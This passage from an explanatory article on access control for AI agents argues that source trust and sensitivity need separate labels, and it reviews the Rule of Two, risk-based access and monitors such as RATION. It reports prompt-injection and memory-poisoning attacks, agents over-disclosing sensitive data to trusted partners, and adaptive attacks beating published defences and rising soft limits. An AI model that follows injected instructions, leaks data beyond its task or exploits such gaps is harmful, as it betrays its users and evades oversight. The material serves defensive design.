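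AWS prevents this by testing safety separately against its own minimum score, so that it is "never averaged away by strong metrics". An agent that falls below the minimum drops a tier immediately, whatever its total score. Another check scans the arguments of each tool call for passwords and keys. In the policy language, a single prohibition overrides any number of permissions. The post gives no test results, so it is evidence of how practitioners design such systems but not of how well they work.

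### How much the settings matter

Someone has to choose the weights and thresholds, and the right values are rarely obvious. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested how much the choice matters for a policy that adjusts an agent's authority as it works. They calculate a readiness score at each step:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk.

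Boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide readiness into six levels of authority. An agent can lose authority faster than it can regain it. If readiness falls by more than 0.10 in one step, the agent immediately drops to the level its new score supports. To rise one level, it needs three consecutive readings at least 0.05 above the upper boundary of its current level.

The researchers simulated 100 runs of 100 steps each. Conditions worsened at step 40 and began to recover at step 60. The policy cut authority in the same step as the deterioration, while a comparison policy that required three readings in both directions took two steps longer. After recovery began, authority first rose again after 10.72 steps on average, compared with 17.14 for the comparison policy. They then varied one setting at a time:

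| Setting | Values tried | Average steps until authority first rose again |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for trust, stability and risk | (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 9.99, 12.58, 10.72, 11.35 |
| Margin above the boundary | 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 | 9.18, 10.72, 12.57 |
| Consecutive readings required | 2, 3, 4 | 9.48, 10.72, 11.74 |
| Size of drop that cuts authority | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | 10.72 each time |

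As expected, a larger margin or a longer run of readings delayed recovery. Changing the weights had no consistent effect, because it moves the score by different amounts in different conditions and so changes when the score crosses a fixed boundary. Shihab and colleagues took the default weights and boundaries from their own earlier study, without calibrating them against data. With these defaults, no agent can earn promotion to the top level, because promotion requires a readiness of 0.85 and even perfect trust and stability with no risk give only 0.80.

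The speed of the decline mattered much more than any of these settings. When the same decline took 5 steps, readiness never fell by more than 0.10 at once in 96 of the 100 runs, and the policy never reduced authority in those runs. Across all 100 runs, agents held more authority than their score supported for an average of 18.92 of the 20 bad steps, compared with 0.81 when the decline was sudden. The slower comparison policy did better on the gradual decline, at about 10 steps, because it checked how low readiness was instead of how fast it fell.

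These results come from synthetic numbers, with no language model and no actual permissions attached to the levels. They still show that a rule based on a sensible-looking score can fail under slightly different conditions.

### What a score does well

Scores are useful for sorting large numbers of sources. Bhardwaj reports that a security company found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then listed in the marketplace for the agent OpenClaw, which later grew to more than 10,700 skills. Few companies could review that many by hand, but they can use a score to review the most doubtful ones first. SkillFortify can also compare combinations of skills that meet a user's requirements and prefer the one whose least trusted skill scores highest. A small error in the score does little harm in these uses because it only changes the order.

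A score can also change with a source's behaviour. When a reliable supplier starts sending bad results, a score based on the last 50 actions soon falls, while a label based on the channel stays the same. AWS's design includes human judgement by capping an agent's safety rating at 70 if operators reject 30% of its proposed actions.

Finally, a score can be one input to a larger decision. In the sales manager's task, the company needs to estimate how far it can rely on the sender of each email. A score based on past behaviour, verified identity and other people's experience would serve well as that estimate, the source trust T. Problems arise when the same score must also determine what the agent may send out.

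### The sales manager's items on one scale

For a single score to cover both questions, it has to rise with source trust T and fall with sensitivity S. A simple formula is

f = wT + (1 − w)(1 − S),

where w is the weight on trust, between 0 and 1. It gives the four items these scores:

| Item | T | S | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, the published price list | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 × 0.9 + 0.50 × 0.9 = 0.90 | 0.90 |
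| E, the unreleased earnings draft | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 × 0.9 + 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.50 | 0.74 |
| W, the anonymous web page | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 × 0.1 + 0.50 × 0.9 = 0.50 | 0.26 |
| M, the email with account details | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 × 0.1 + 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 0.10 |

The engine has eight decisions to make: whether each of the four items may steer the agent, and whether each may go to the customer. Under the company's policy, P and E may steer the agent, P and W may go to the customer, and the engine should refuse M until a person approves it.

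At w = 0.5, the earnings draft (E) and the anonymous web page (W) have the same score, although they need opposite treatment. A steering threshold of 0.5 or less lets the page steer the agent, and a higher one stops the agent from using the draft in its internal work. A release threshold of 0.5 or less lets the draft out, and a higher one holds back a page that anyone can read online. At least one steering decision and one release decision must be wrong, so the best possible result is two mistakes in eight decisions.

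Raising w to 0.8 separates E from W, and a steering threshold of 0.6 then gets all four steering decisions right. Because E now scores higher than W, no release threshold can block E and permit W. A threshold of 0.8 blocks both and a threshold of 0.2 permits both, so one of the eight decisions is wrong either way. The company would presumably block both, since losing a sentence about competitors does far less harm than leaking the earnings.

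This better result requires a separate threshold for each use. If the company sets only one, every item gets the same answer for steering as for release. E and W each need a yes for one use and a no for the other, so the engine gets each of them wrong once, whatever the value of w. Leaving sensitivity out of the score (w = 1) also causes errors, because P then ties with E and W ties with M, which makes two of the release decisions wrong.

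Another option is to have a person review items with middling scores. At w = 0.5, a review band from 0.3 to 0.7 would contain only E and W, and the engine would make no wrong decision by itself. But the manager would have to make four of the eight decisions, and couldn't tell from a score of 0.5 whether the problem was the source or the secrecy. The engine would also refuse M outright, although M is the only item the company wanted reviewed.

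Combining trust and sensitivity into one score also causes mistakes when scores aren't tied. At w = 0.8, a public page with T = 0.4 and S = 0 scores 0.52, while a highly secret memo with T = 0.6 and S = 1 scores 0.48. With a steering threshold of 0.5, the page may steer the agent but the memo may not, even though the memo's source is more trustworthy. The page passes because disclosing it would do no harm, which has no bearing on whether the agent should act on it.

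### Why a better formula does not help

The remaining mistake does not come from the choice of a weighted sum. Take any score f, however complicated, and any two thresholds with θ₁ ≤ θ₂. Every item that passes the higher threshold also passes the lower one:

{x : f(x) ≥ θ₂} ⊆ {x : f(x) ≥ θ₁}.

The sets of items that a single score permits for different uses are therefore always nested. The company's policy requires {P, E} for steering and {P, W} for release, which are not nested because E is only in the first set and W is only in the second.

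The score must satisfy f(E) > f(W) to let E steer the agent and stop W from doing so, but it must satisfy f(W) > f(E) to release W and hold back E. No score can satisfy both conditions. Caps, decay and machine learning change the value of f, but they cannot change this result as long as both uses compare the same score with a threshold and a higher score is always better.

Packing both labels into one number gets around the proof. If the first digit is 10T and the second is 10S, P becomes 91, E becomes 99, W becomes 11 and M becomes 19. The engine can then permit steering when the first digit is at least 5 and release when the second is at most 5, which makes all eight decisions correct. However, the number is no longer a trust score. E has the highest value of the four but isn't the safest item, and nobody can use the number without splitting it back into its two parts.

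A company could also calculate the score twice, with w = 0.8 for steering and w = 0.2 for release. At w = 0.2 the web page scores 0.74 and the earnings draft 0.26, so a threshold of 0.5 sorts all four items correctly for release. This works because each question now has its own score. Both scores still mix source trust with sensitivity, but setting w to 1 for steering and 0 for release would make them separate labels.

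A single score works if every item is like P or M, with trusted material always public and untrusted material always secret. The two sets then coincide, and one threshold is enough. But offices handle many items like E and W. Most internal documents come from trusted colleagues and should stay inside, and most of the web is public and written by strangers.

### One level for both classical rules

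The military models from the 1970s have a related problem. The University of Texas at Austin lecture slides *Modeling Integrity* describe Biba's integrity rules as the dual, or mirror image, of the Bell-LaPadula secrecy rules. Suppose an administrator wants to enforce both sets of rules but gives each program s and each file o a single level, l, for both secrecy and integrity.

For s to read o, the secrecy rule requires l(o) ≤ l(s) and the integrity rule requires l(s) ≤ l(o). Both hold only if

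l(s) = l(o).

For writing, the rules require l(s) ≤ l(o) and l(o) ≤ l(s), so the two levels must again be equal. Every program can then read and write only at its own level, and no information moves between levels.

In the sales example, the draft could have a shared level of 0.9 and the web page a level of 0.1, since each item's trust equals its sensitivity. An agent at 0.9 could read the draft but not the web page, and an agent at 0.1 could read the web page but not the draft, so no agent could work with both. No single level suits the price list, because a high one would mark it as secret and a low one would mark it as untrusted.

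The administrator can remove the deadlock by reversing one of the scales, so that a high level means both trusted and public. The secrecy and integrity rules then become the same inequality, and information can flow from higher levels to lower ones. The single trust score runs in this direction. P and M now fit on the scale, but E and W do not, because the draft is trusted but secret and the page is untrusted but public. In either direction, a single scale can describe only two of the four items correctly.

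### False memories and the weight on trust

An experiment from August 2026 shows what can happen when a real system adds trust to another quantity. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested Aegis, an open-source memory store for agents that Karunanidhi's company develops. When an agent asks it a question, Aegis ranks the stored memories and returns the best fifteen. The score of a memory is

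a × similarity + b × trust + three smaller terms,

where similarity measures how closely the memory matches the question, and the smaller terms cover past usefulness, age and details of provenance. Trust depends on the channel, with 0 for untrusted channels, 0.5 for unknown ones, 0.7 for internal ones, 0.85 for privileged ones and 1 for the system itself. The product originally used a = 0.60 and b = 0.15.

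The test used LongMemEval, a standard benchmark in which the answer to each question is hidden in a long chat history. For 120 questions, Karunanidhi had a language model invent a wrong answer and write three short exchanges that stated it in wording close to the question. In one case, the user has 20 Spotify playlists, and the false memory gives the number as 15. These 360 false memories made up about 1.2% of the stored material. The false memories were labelled untrusted, and the original conversations were labelled internal.

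Aegis also screens new memories for attacks. It caught 83.2% of injected instructions on a separate benchmark. The screening stopped none of the 360 false memories. Those memories contained no instructions, and nothing in the text of a false statement distinguishes it from a true one.

| Stored material | Weight on trust (b) | Correct answers | False memories as a share of those returned |
|---|---|---|---|
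| Original | Not applicable | 0.850 | 0% |
| With false memories | Trust ignored | 0.300 | 20.0% |
| With false memories | 0.15 | 0.317 | 20.0% |
| With false memories | 0.35 | 0.475 | 8.8% |

Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300 when trust was ignored. A 20% share is three of fifteen memories, so on average all three false memories for a question reached the model. At the original weight, trust made no statistically detectable difference (p = 0.80).

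A short calculation explains why. Let u be the similarity of an untrusted false memory and v that of an internal true one, and assume that the smaller terms are equal. The false memory ranks higher if

a × u > a × v + 0.7b, that is, if u − v > 0.7b / a.

With the original weights, the right-hand side is 0.7 × 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false memories copied the question's wording, so they were on average about 0.32 more similar to it than the true ones, which was more than enough to offset the penalty.

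Karunanidhi then changed the weights to a = 0.45 and b = 0.35, which raised the margin to 0.544. Accuracy recovered to 0.475, and the share of questions for which a false memory ranked first fell from 100% to 2%. But a margin this large can also exclude legitimate memories from untrusted sources. Similarity cannot exceed 1, so once fifteen internal memories have a similarity above 0.456, no untrusted memory can be among the fifteen results, even if it matches the question perfectly.

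Two further tests separated the untrusted label from hostile content. In one, Karunanidhi marked harmless material, 18.7% of the total, as untrusted and added the same false memories. The higher weight raised accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700. This increase overstates the defence's benefit, because none of the material marked as untrusted contained an answer, and removing it also reduced distraction.

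In the other test there were no false memories, but the passages containing the answers arrived through an untrusted channel. Accuracy fell from 0.858 with trust ignored to 0.0417 with the higher weight on trust. At that weight, none of the passages with the answers reached the model for any of the 120 questions, and 96.2% of its replies stated that it could not answer.

The higher weight thus blocked harmless untrusted memories more effectively than the attack's false ones. It removed every harmless untrusted memory in the two later tests, but in the earlier test it still let through an average of more than one false memory per question. An attacker can write text that resembles the expected question, which an honest source has no reason to do.

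Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works for this kind of sum, because any weight large enough to stop the attacker also excludes honest untrusted content. The measurements do not fully establish this, because they cover only two settings, with b/a at 0.25 and 0.78, and a ratio just above 0.46 would already raise the margin past the attacker's 0.32. The claim that no ratio in between works rests on an argument about how similar ordinary memories are to one another, and it may not hold for other stores or similarity measures.

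Karunanidhi suggests limiting the number of returned memories from untrusted sources instead of lowering their scores. A limit of, say, three in fifteen could still let needed evidence through. Nobody has tested this on Aegis, and false memories that imitate the question would probably take those three places first.

The experiment covers steering but not release, because no memory was secret and the attacker used false memories to cause a wrong answer, not to obtain information. Aegis adds trust to relevance, while the sales example combines trust with sensitivity. Both have the same fault, because points for something unrelated to trust can make up for a lack of it. The drop to 0.0417 is an extreme case, since all the answers came from untrusted channels. By Karunanidhi's reasoning, a store with 10% of its answers in untrusted material would lose about 10% of them.

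### Trust between agents and excess disclosure

The opposite mistake is to treat trust as permission to release information. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) studied this mistake with pairs of agents, in which one held sensitive information and the other asked for help with a task. The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and counted how often the first disclosed more than the task required. Trust here concerns the recipient of the information, not its supplier, but the number serves the same purpose as a trust score that governs release.

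In a typical case, a project manager's agent asks for the team's personnel costs to plan next quarter's budget. It needs only the total. An answer that lists names and salaries counts as over-exposure. The researchers wrote 19 scenarios set in companies, deep-sea archaeology and a Mars colony, and collected 1,488 conversations. The share with over-exposure rose with trust for all four models:

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
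|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

These figures come from agents running on AgentScope, a software framework for connecting agents. With DeepSeek on two other frameworks, over-exposure rose from 38% to 56% on one and from 26% to 47% on the other. The pattern holds on average, but in a few scenarios the agents disclosed less at higher trust. Urgent or unexpected requests led to over-exposure in 41% of conversations, compared with 20% for impersonation attempts, which the agents seem to have recognised more easily.

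The experiment's design may account for part of the effect. Xu and colleagues designed the trust value to both loosen the checks on disclosure and make answers more detailed. An agent with looser checks and longer answers would be expected to disclose more, whether or not the model itself tends to confide in trusted partners. The measure can also count information that the recipient needs as over-exposure. In one scenario, an employee asks the manager for the door code to a burning warehouse to save the gold inside, and the strictest version of the measure treats sharing the code as over-exposure.

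The researchers also report that higher trust helped the agents complete their tasks, so raising trust would improve cooperation but also increase disclosure. The evidence for the improvement is unclear because the success rates given for Llama-3-8B are identical to its over-exposure rates, and the chart cited in support plots over-exposure.

Despite these reservations, the payroll case shows why trust alone cannot decide whether to release data. The budget requires only the salary total, however reliable the project manager is. If the trust score rose with reliability, it would eventually pass any fixed threshold and the manager would receive the individual salaries without needing them any more than before.

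Xu and colleagues tried two defences with DeepSeek and Llama. One divided each secret among several agents, so that no single agent could reveal all of it. The other added a guardian agent that checked answers before they went out. At a trust value of 0.9, over-exposure fell from 50% to about 40% for DeepSeek and from 71% to 36–38% for Llama. Both rates were still far higher than at a trust value of 0.1 with no defence.

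## How two separate labels decide access

The two-label model compares source trust and sensitivity with separate limits. Every action has a trust floor, which is the lowest source trust that content may have and still steer the action. Every recipient has a sensitivity ceiling, which is the highest sensitivity that content may have and still reach that recipient. Let T(x) and S(x) be the trust and sensitivity of item x, τ the action's floor and σ the recipient's ceiling. Then:

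- x may steer the action only if T(x) ≥ τ.
- x may go to the recipient only if S(x) ≤ σ.

Many actions, such as sending an email, involve both steering and release. The policy engine allows such an action only if everything that steered it passes the trust test and everything it releases passes the sensitivity test. If there are several recipients, the lowest of their ceilings applies.

The limits depend on the action and the recipient. A company might let almost anything influence a private draft but require high trust for a payment, and the finance director's inbox would have a much higher ceiling than a customer's. Suppose the sales manager's company sets a floor of 0.5 for the decisions below and a ceiling of 0.5 for the customer:

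| Item | T | S | Influence next quarter's discounts (internal) | Appear as a quotation in the email | Set the discount offered in the email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, the published price list | 0.9 | 0.1 | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| E, the unreleased earnings draft | 0.9 | 0.9 | Permit | Refuse | Refuse, too sensitive |
| W, the anonymous web page | 0.1 | 0.1 | Refuse | Permit | Refuse, not trusted enough |
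| M, the email with account details | 0.1 | 0.9 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse on both counts |

The single score could not produce the eight decisions in the internal and quotation columns, because its permitted sets are always nested. Two labels get all eight right. The last column needs both tests, because a discount based on the earnings draft would give the customer a hint about the draft's contents. Only M fails both tests, so the company can configure the engine to send items that fail both to a person for review.

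Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, consider enforcing only one of the tests. With the release test alone, hostile content can still steer the agent but cannot make it send information to people who aren't entitled to it. With the steering test alone, the agent can send secrets to outsiders, but only when nothing untrusted influenced the decision. The researchers assume that such disclosures are intentional, which is reasonable if the manager ordered the disclosure but not if the model added a margin figure unprompted. They also warn that models misread instructions even when all their data is trustworthy.

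### Why some labels cannot be ranked

One pair of labels is less restricted than another if it is at least as trusted and no more sensitive. In symbols, (T₁, S₁) is at or below (T₂, S₂) when

T₁ ≥ T₂ and S₁ ≤ S₂.

Content with the lower pair passes every test that content with the higher pair passes. P is therefore at the bottom and M at the top. E and W are side by side between them, because E is more trusted than W but also more sensitive. Which of the two is safer depends on the use.

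Mathematicians call this arrangement a product lattice. It is a product because it combines two separate scales, and a lattice because any two labels have a lowest label at or above both and a highest label at or below both, even if neither outranks the other. For E and W, those are the labels of M and P. Costa and colleagues illustrate the idea with the smallest useful version, which has four labels because data is either trusted or untrusted and either public or secret.

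Pairs that cannot be ranked, like E and W, are common. If trust and sensitivity were unrelated and items were spread evenly over both scales, half of all pairs would be impossible to rank, because the more trusted item would also be the more sensitive one half the time.

When a file's sensitivity label is a list of permitted readers, files can't always be ranked even by sensitivity alone. A file for Alice and Bob is neither more nor less secret than a file for Bob and Carol. The release test uses only the file's own list, so it doesn't need a ranking.

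### One tool call through the policy engine

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* includes a complete policy for an agent that posts messages to a channel in Teams, the company's chat program. In its sample tool call, the agent tries to post that a new model will be announced on Friday. The call as a whole is labeled "untrusted" because the agent's model produced it after reading untrusted material. The message text has its own label, which marks it as trusted and lists two users who may read it.

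The engine then works through these steps:

1. It checks the label on the whole call. If the label were "trusted", the engine would allow the call immediately.
2. Since the label is "untrusted", it gets the channel's current member list from the Teams server.
3. It removes the permitted readers from that list, which leaves the members who may not read the message.
4. If nobody is left, it allows the call.
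5. If anybody is left, it asks a person to decide and names the users who would gain access.

If the channel has three members and only two are permitted readers, the engine asks about the third. If that member leaves, the engine will allow an identical call without asking. The policy's final rule is a refusal, which applies only if the engine cannot complete the comparison, for example because the member lookup failed.

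This policy is looser than the two-label rule, because passing either test is enough:

| Did untrusted content influence the call? | May every recipient read the message? | Two-label rule | Microsoft's Teams policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| No | No | Refuse | Allow |
| Yes | Yes | Refuse | Allow |
| Yes | No | Refuse | Ask a person |

The policy prevents a prompt injection from disclosing a secret without a person's approval, which is its stated purpose. But an attacker could still make the agent post a false announcement to colleagues who are entitled to read it. The agent could also post the earnings draft to a channel that included customers if the context contained only the manager's request and trusted company files.

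In another example from the article, an agent could disclose data by accident. Alex asks it to deal with unanswered emails, including one from Priya that previews the quarterly sales figures and one from Marco, who wants the figures but isn't authorised to see them. A release test stops the agent from putting the figures in its reply to Marco, even though there is no attack. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the reply could include them. The Teams policy would catch this mistake only if the engine treated Alex's inbox as untrusted.

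Labels on individual arguments allow finer rules. Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted source for the decision to send a message and for the recipient's address, while allowing untrusted material in the message body. The sales manager's agent could then include a sentence from the anonymous page in an email to the address the manager supplied. The system has to keep the page's text away from the model that chooses the tool call to be sure that the page did not influence the address.

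### Redaction, review and isolation

When an item fails a test, the engine can sometimes save the task by changing what the agent sends or reads.

Redaction removes the sensitive part of a document so that the rest can be released. In an example from Shivakumar and colleagues, an agent has to send Alice the public parts of a private report. A tool written by the application's developers copies only the approved fields and labels the copy Public, while the original stays Confidential. The engine rejects the original and accepts the copy. The tool has to redact correctly, because changing a label does not remove secrets from the text.

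The researchers also found a gap in their own policy. It required the email's text to come from the redaction tool but did not check the tool's input. An attacker could have the agent redact some other document and send that to Alice, using up the one release the task allowed. Requiring the input to be the original report closes the gap and still allows the work to be done in all six legitimate orders.

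A fixed form can do the same job for routine messages. *The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock published by the internet company Cloudflare, describes an agent that compares financial ledgers every night. It reports to the finance team through a form that accepts only a status and numerical totals. The form has no free-text field, so the agent can't include an account history. The sales manager's agent couldn't use such a form, because customers expect messages written in sentences.

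Human review suits cases like M. Microsoft recommends that the approval prompt show where the untrusted data came from and who would gain access. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that approval can control whether an agent sends data, but it does not undo the agent's earlier reading of sensitive records or close other routes by which they could leak. Reviewers also tire of constant approval requests, which Silverlock compares to the Windows feature that asked users to confirm so many actions that they clicked through without reading.

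Isolation lets the agent use untrusted text without putting it in the main model's context. A second model, which has no tools, reads the web page and answers a question from the main model. Software restricts the answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no. If the question is whether the competitor's list price is lower, the answer cannot contain an instruction to email somebody else.

Costa and colleagues include an answer's format in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted free text. An answer chosen from k options carries at most log₂ k bits of information, or 1 bit for yes or no. The attacker can still choose the answer, so an untrusted yes or no would be a poor basis for deciding whether to pay an invoice. Ten yes-or-no answers together allow 1,024 combinations, which gives the attacker more outcomes to choose from.

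The same technique can limit what leaks from a secret document, but even a short answer can do great harm. For example, a yes or no to whether prices will rise next quarter may reveal exactly what the company wants to hide.

### Rules for whole sessions

Many agent systems don't track which item influenced which argument. Simpler rules depend only on what the agent can do during a session.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) is named after the combination that EchoLeak exploited: private data, untrusted content and external communication. Willison counts almost any web request as external communication, and even a link shown for the user to click. Companies have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the route through which data could leave, but they can't do this for users who connect tools from several suppliers, so he advises those users to avoid the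 combination entirely.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state, such as by editing or deleting something, or communicate externally.

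An agent that needs all three must have a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta modeled the rule on one from the Chromium browser project. As Willison notes in *Chromium Docs* (2025), that project has told programmers since 2019 to combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

Meta applies its rule to an email assistant that could receive a malicious message. The designer can let it read mail only from trusted senders (B and C), remove its access to private data (A and C), or require a person to check any draft to an untrusted recipient before the assistant sends it (A and B). An agent may also switch between these combinations during a session. It could start with web access and no private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally when it gains access to internal systems.

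These rules are easy to apply, but they can disagree with the two-label rule in both directions:

| What the agent does | Rule of Two | Two-label rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reads company files and the anonymous page, then emails the customer a reply quoting only P and W | Requires supervision | Permits, if isolation kept W from steering the send |
| Reads only trusted company files, then includes a figure from E in an email to the customer | Permits (B and C) | Refuses the release |
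| Has no private data, reads W and follows its instruction to delete public product pages | Permits (A and C) | Refuses the steering |
| Reads E and W, then repeats a false claim from W to the manager | Permits (A and B) | Permits, unless the company sets a trust floor for answers |

The first row shows the drawback of a rule that considers what the agent can do but not what it sends. Switching would not help, because the agent has to send the reply after reading the company's files. A practitioner at the security company Sophos argues in SC Media, a security news site, that this conflict is typical because people want agents that can read their data, understand outside information and act on both.

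In the second row, data leaks without an attacker. Meta states that its rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, so a company that follows the rule still needs a separate check on data releases.

Willison welcomed the Rule of Two in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) because the trifecta covers only data theft, while Meta's rule also covers changes of state. He later added the problem shown in the third row, that untrusted input combined with the ability to change state can do harm even when the agent has no access to private data. Meta's diagram had marked that combination as safe. Willison noted that an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity.

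Silverlock's "Trust Ratchet" bases its restrictions on what the agent has read. When the agent requests protected data, the software holds the data back, closes the outgoing routes named in the policy, and releases the data once every part of the system has confirmed the change. In the ledger example, a memo tells the agent to attach the full account history to a support case at an outside company. The agent tries but fails, because the software closed that route before the agent saw any protected data.

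Under this scheme, the sales manager's agent could email the customer after reading the price list but not after opening the earnings draft. Once a channel such as email is blocked, nobody can unblock it during the task, so opening one unnecessary file could stop the agent from finishing the task. Silverlock accepts that a broad policy will block harmless actions along with hostile ones.

### Graded risk

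A fixed limit treats a one-in-a-million danger in the same way as a likely one. Expected loss weighs the harm of a leak by its probability:

expected loss = P(source is hostile) × P(attack succeeds if the source is hostile) × harm.

Suppose 2% of anonymous vendor pages contain an attack and 10% of these attacks would succeed. The combined probability is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002. For a file from a colleague, suppose the chance of an attack is 0.01%, which gives 0.0001 × 0.10 = 0.00001. The figures are illustrative:

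| Content that could steer the agent | Material the agent could leak | Probability | Harm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous page | Draft press release | 0.002 | $5,000 | $10 |
| Anonymous page | Customers' account details | 0.002 | $2,000,000 | $4,000 |
| Colleague's file | Customers' account details | 0.00001 | $2,000,000 | $20 |

If asking a person costs $50 in working time, the engine should ask only when the anonymous page could cause account details to leak. Two fixed labels could produce the same three decisions, but the calculation also shows how much could be lost in each.

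The formula counts only leaks caused by attacks. If the agent accidentally emails the earnings draft to the customer, the formula gives a loss close to zero because no source is hostile, although the harm is certain. A company that uses expected loss therefore has to add the risk of accidental disclosure or keep the sensitivity ceiling as a separate test.

A single trust score f(x) fails because it is the same for every use of an item. Expected loss R(x, a) is also a single number, but it depends on both the item x and the agent's action a. It is low when E guides internal planning and high when the agent sends E to a customer, and the order is reversed for W. The company can therefore let the agent use E for planning and send W to customers without contradiction. The two labels also remain separate inputs, since source trust affects the probability of harm and sensitivity affects its severity.

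### From intelligence sharing to agents

Risk-based access control arose because fixed clearance rules kept US intelligence analysts from sharing information they needed. Some organisations responded with informal exceptions that nobody tracked. In 2004 JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed measuring the risk of access and trading it in tokens. One token might represent the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document on screen for one day.

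Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues developed the idea at IBM and the US Department of Defense in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (2007). They defined risk as the probability of damage multiplied by its value, and replaced the yes-or-no decision with bands of risk. The system allows access when the risk is below a "soft boundary" and refuses it when the risk is above a "hard boundary". Between the two, it allows access with precautions such as closer auditing or running the program in a sandbox.

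Access in the middle bands also uses up a personal risk budget. If the soft boundary is 10 and the hard boundary is 100, an access with a risk of 35 uses 25 units. Managers periodically compare each person's results with the risks they took and adjust the budgets. Cheng and colleagues admit that the probabilities are guesses, but argue that every access policy is a guess about future behaviour and that theirs makes the guess explicit.

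This works less well for agents. People have a reason to use a risk budget carefully if their pay depends on it, but agents don't. An agent could also make thousands of slightly risky requests without using any of its budget, because accesses below the soft boundary don't count against it. According to the abstract of *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences*, malicious users may do damage before the mitigating steps take effect. For instance, closer auditing can show who received a leaked file but can't get it back.

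Several recent proposals adapt the idea to agents. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) gives every tool a risk score and has a language model combine the scores for a task, for example by taking their maximum or a weighted sum. Five tools with a risk of 2 each have a maximum of 2 but a plain sum of 10, so the maximum does not reflect accumulated risk, while the sum can make a long harmless task look dangerous. The model also reports how uncertain it is about the permissions it has chosen. This separate figure is useful because a low risk estimate is unreliable if the model had no good basis for it.

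*SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, proposes allowing an action only if its risk is below the system's current level of trust. Its risk calculation measures sensitivity by the number of bits that could leak, which is a poor measure of harm when the secret is a yes or no answer. By itself, this rule also allows a sufficiently trusted agent to release sensitive material to a recipient who doesn't need it.

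Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, concentrate on risk that builds up during a task. A false log entry could persuade an agent to restart a service again and again, for example. Each restart would be permitted, but together they would keep the service offline. RATION enforces two sorts of limits:

- Hard limits come from the user's request, such as a named recipient or a maximum payment, and from a list of tools suited to that type of task. The monitor blocks any call that breaks one.
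- Soft limits come from past runs of similar tasks. They cover the total number of tool calls, the number that change data or involve a third party, and the amount of text processed. If the agent exceeds one, the monitor holds the call and tells the agent to reconsider.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to process a price quote and acknowledge it by email. The quote contains instructions to email an outside auditor and add the auditor to the system. The monitor blocks the email because the user named a different recipient. It holds further attempts once the number of data-changing calls passes the soft limit, and the agent gives up on the injected task.

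By default, each soft limit is the 95th percentile of past harmless runs. If new tasks resemble old ones, about 5% of harmless runs will exceed any given limit, and between 5% and 15% will exceed at least one of the three. To avoid constant interruptions, RATION multiplies a limit by 1.5 after each warning. A limit of 10 calls becomes 15, then 22.5, then 33.75. An agent that keeps following the attacker's instructions can therefore continue past the soft limits as they rise, but the hard limits stay fixed.

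RATION limits an agent's activity without estimating the harm expected from a particular disclosure. If the sales manager's agent sends the customer one email containing a margin figure from the earnings draft, the recipient is correct and the number of calls is normal. Without a sensitivity label on the draft, these rules would not block the email.

### When the attacker adapts

Estimates based on past attacks assume that future attacks will be similar. Insurers can make this assumption about storms, but attackers can study a defence and change their methods.

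*The Attacker Moves Second*, which Willison discusses in his November 2025 post, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. The new tests let attackers refine their attempts against each defence, using automated search and an online competition with 500 participants. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and the human attackers defeated all 12.

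A change in the estimated attack success rate can reverse an access decision. Suppose 2% of pages are hostile, a leak would cost $500,000 and fixed test attacks succeed 1% of the time. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.01 × $500,000 = $100. If attackers adapt and succeed 90% of the time, it rises to $9,000. A company that requires review when the expected loss reaches $1,000 would allow the action under the first estimate but review it under the second.

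The share of hostile sources also changes. SC Media reports that a Google study of public web pages found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025. If the share of hostile pages rose by the same proportion, the expected loss would rise from $100 to $132. That change is small compared with the ninetyfold error from testing only fixed attacks. Attackers may also concentrate on whatever the engine currently rates as low-risk, so applying the policy can make its own estimates wrong.

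A cautious company can assume that every attack succeeds, so that expected loss depends only on the chance that the source is hostile and the harm that would follow. If it also assumes that every untrusted source is hostile, the expected loss equals the harm, and comparing it with a limit amounts to capping how sensitive the released data can be. Against a capable attacker, a fixed test on release therefore replaces graded risk. Probabilities are more dependable for accidents, because a company can count how often its agent includes a confidential figure in an ordinary email, and the agent will not change its behavior to exploit the estimate.

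## How labels carry over to summaries, memory and later steps

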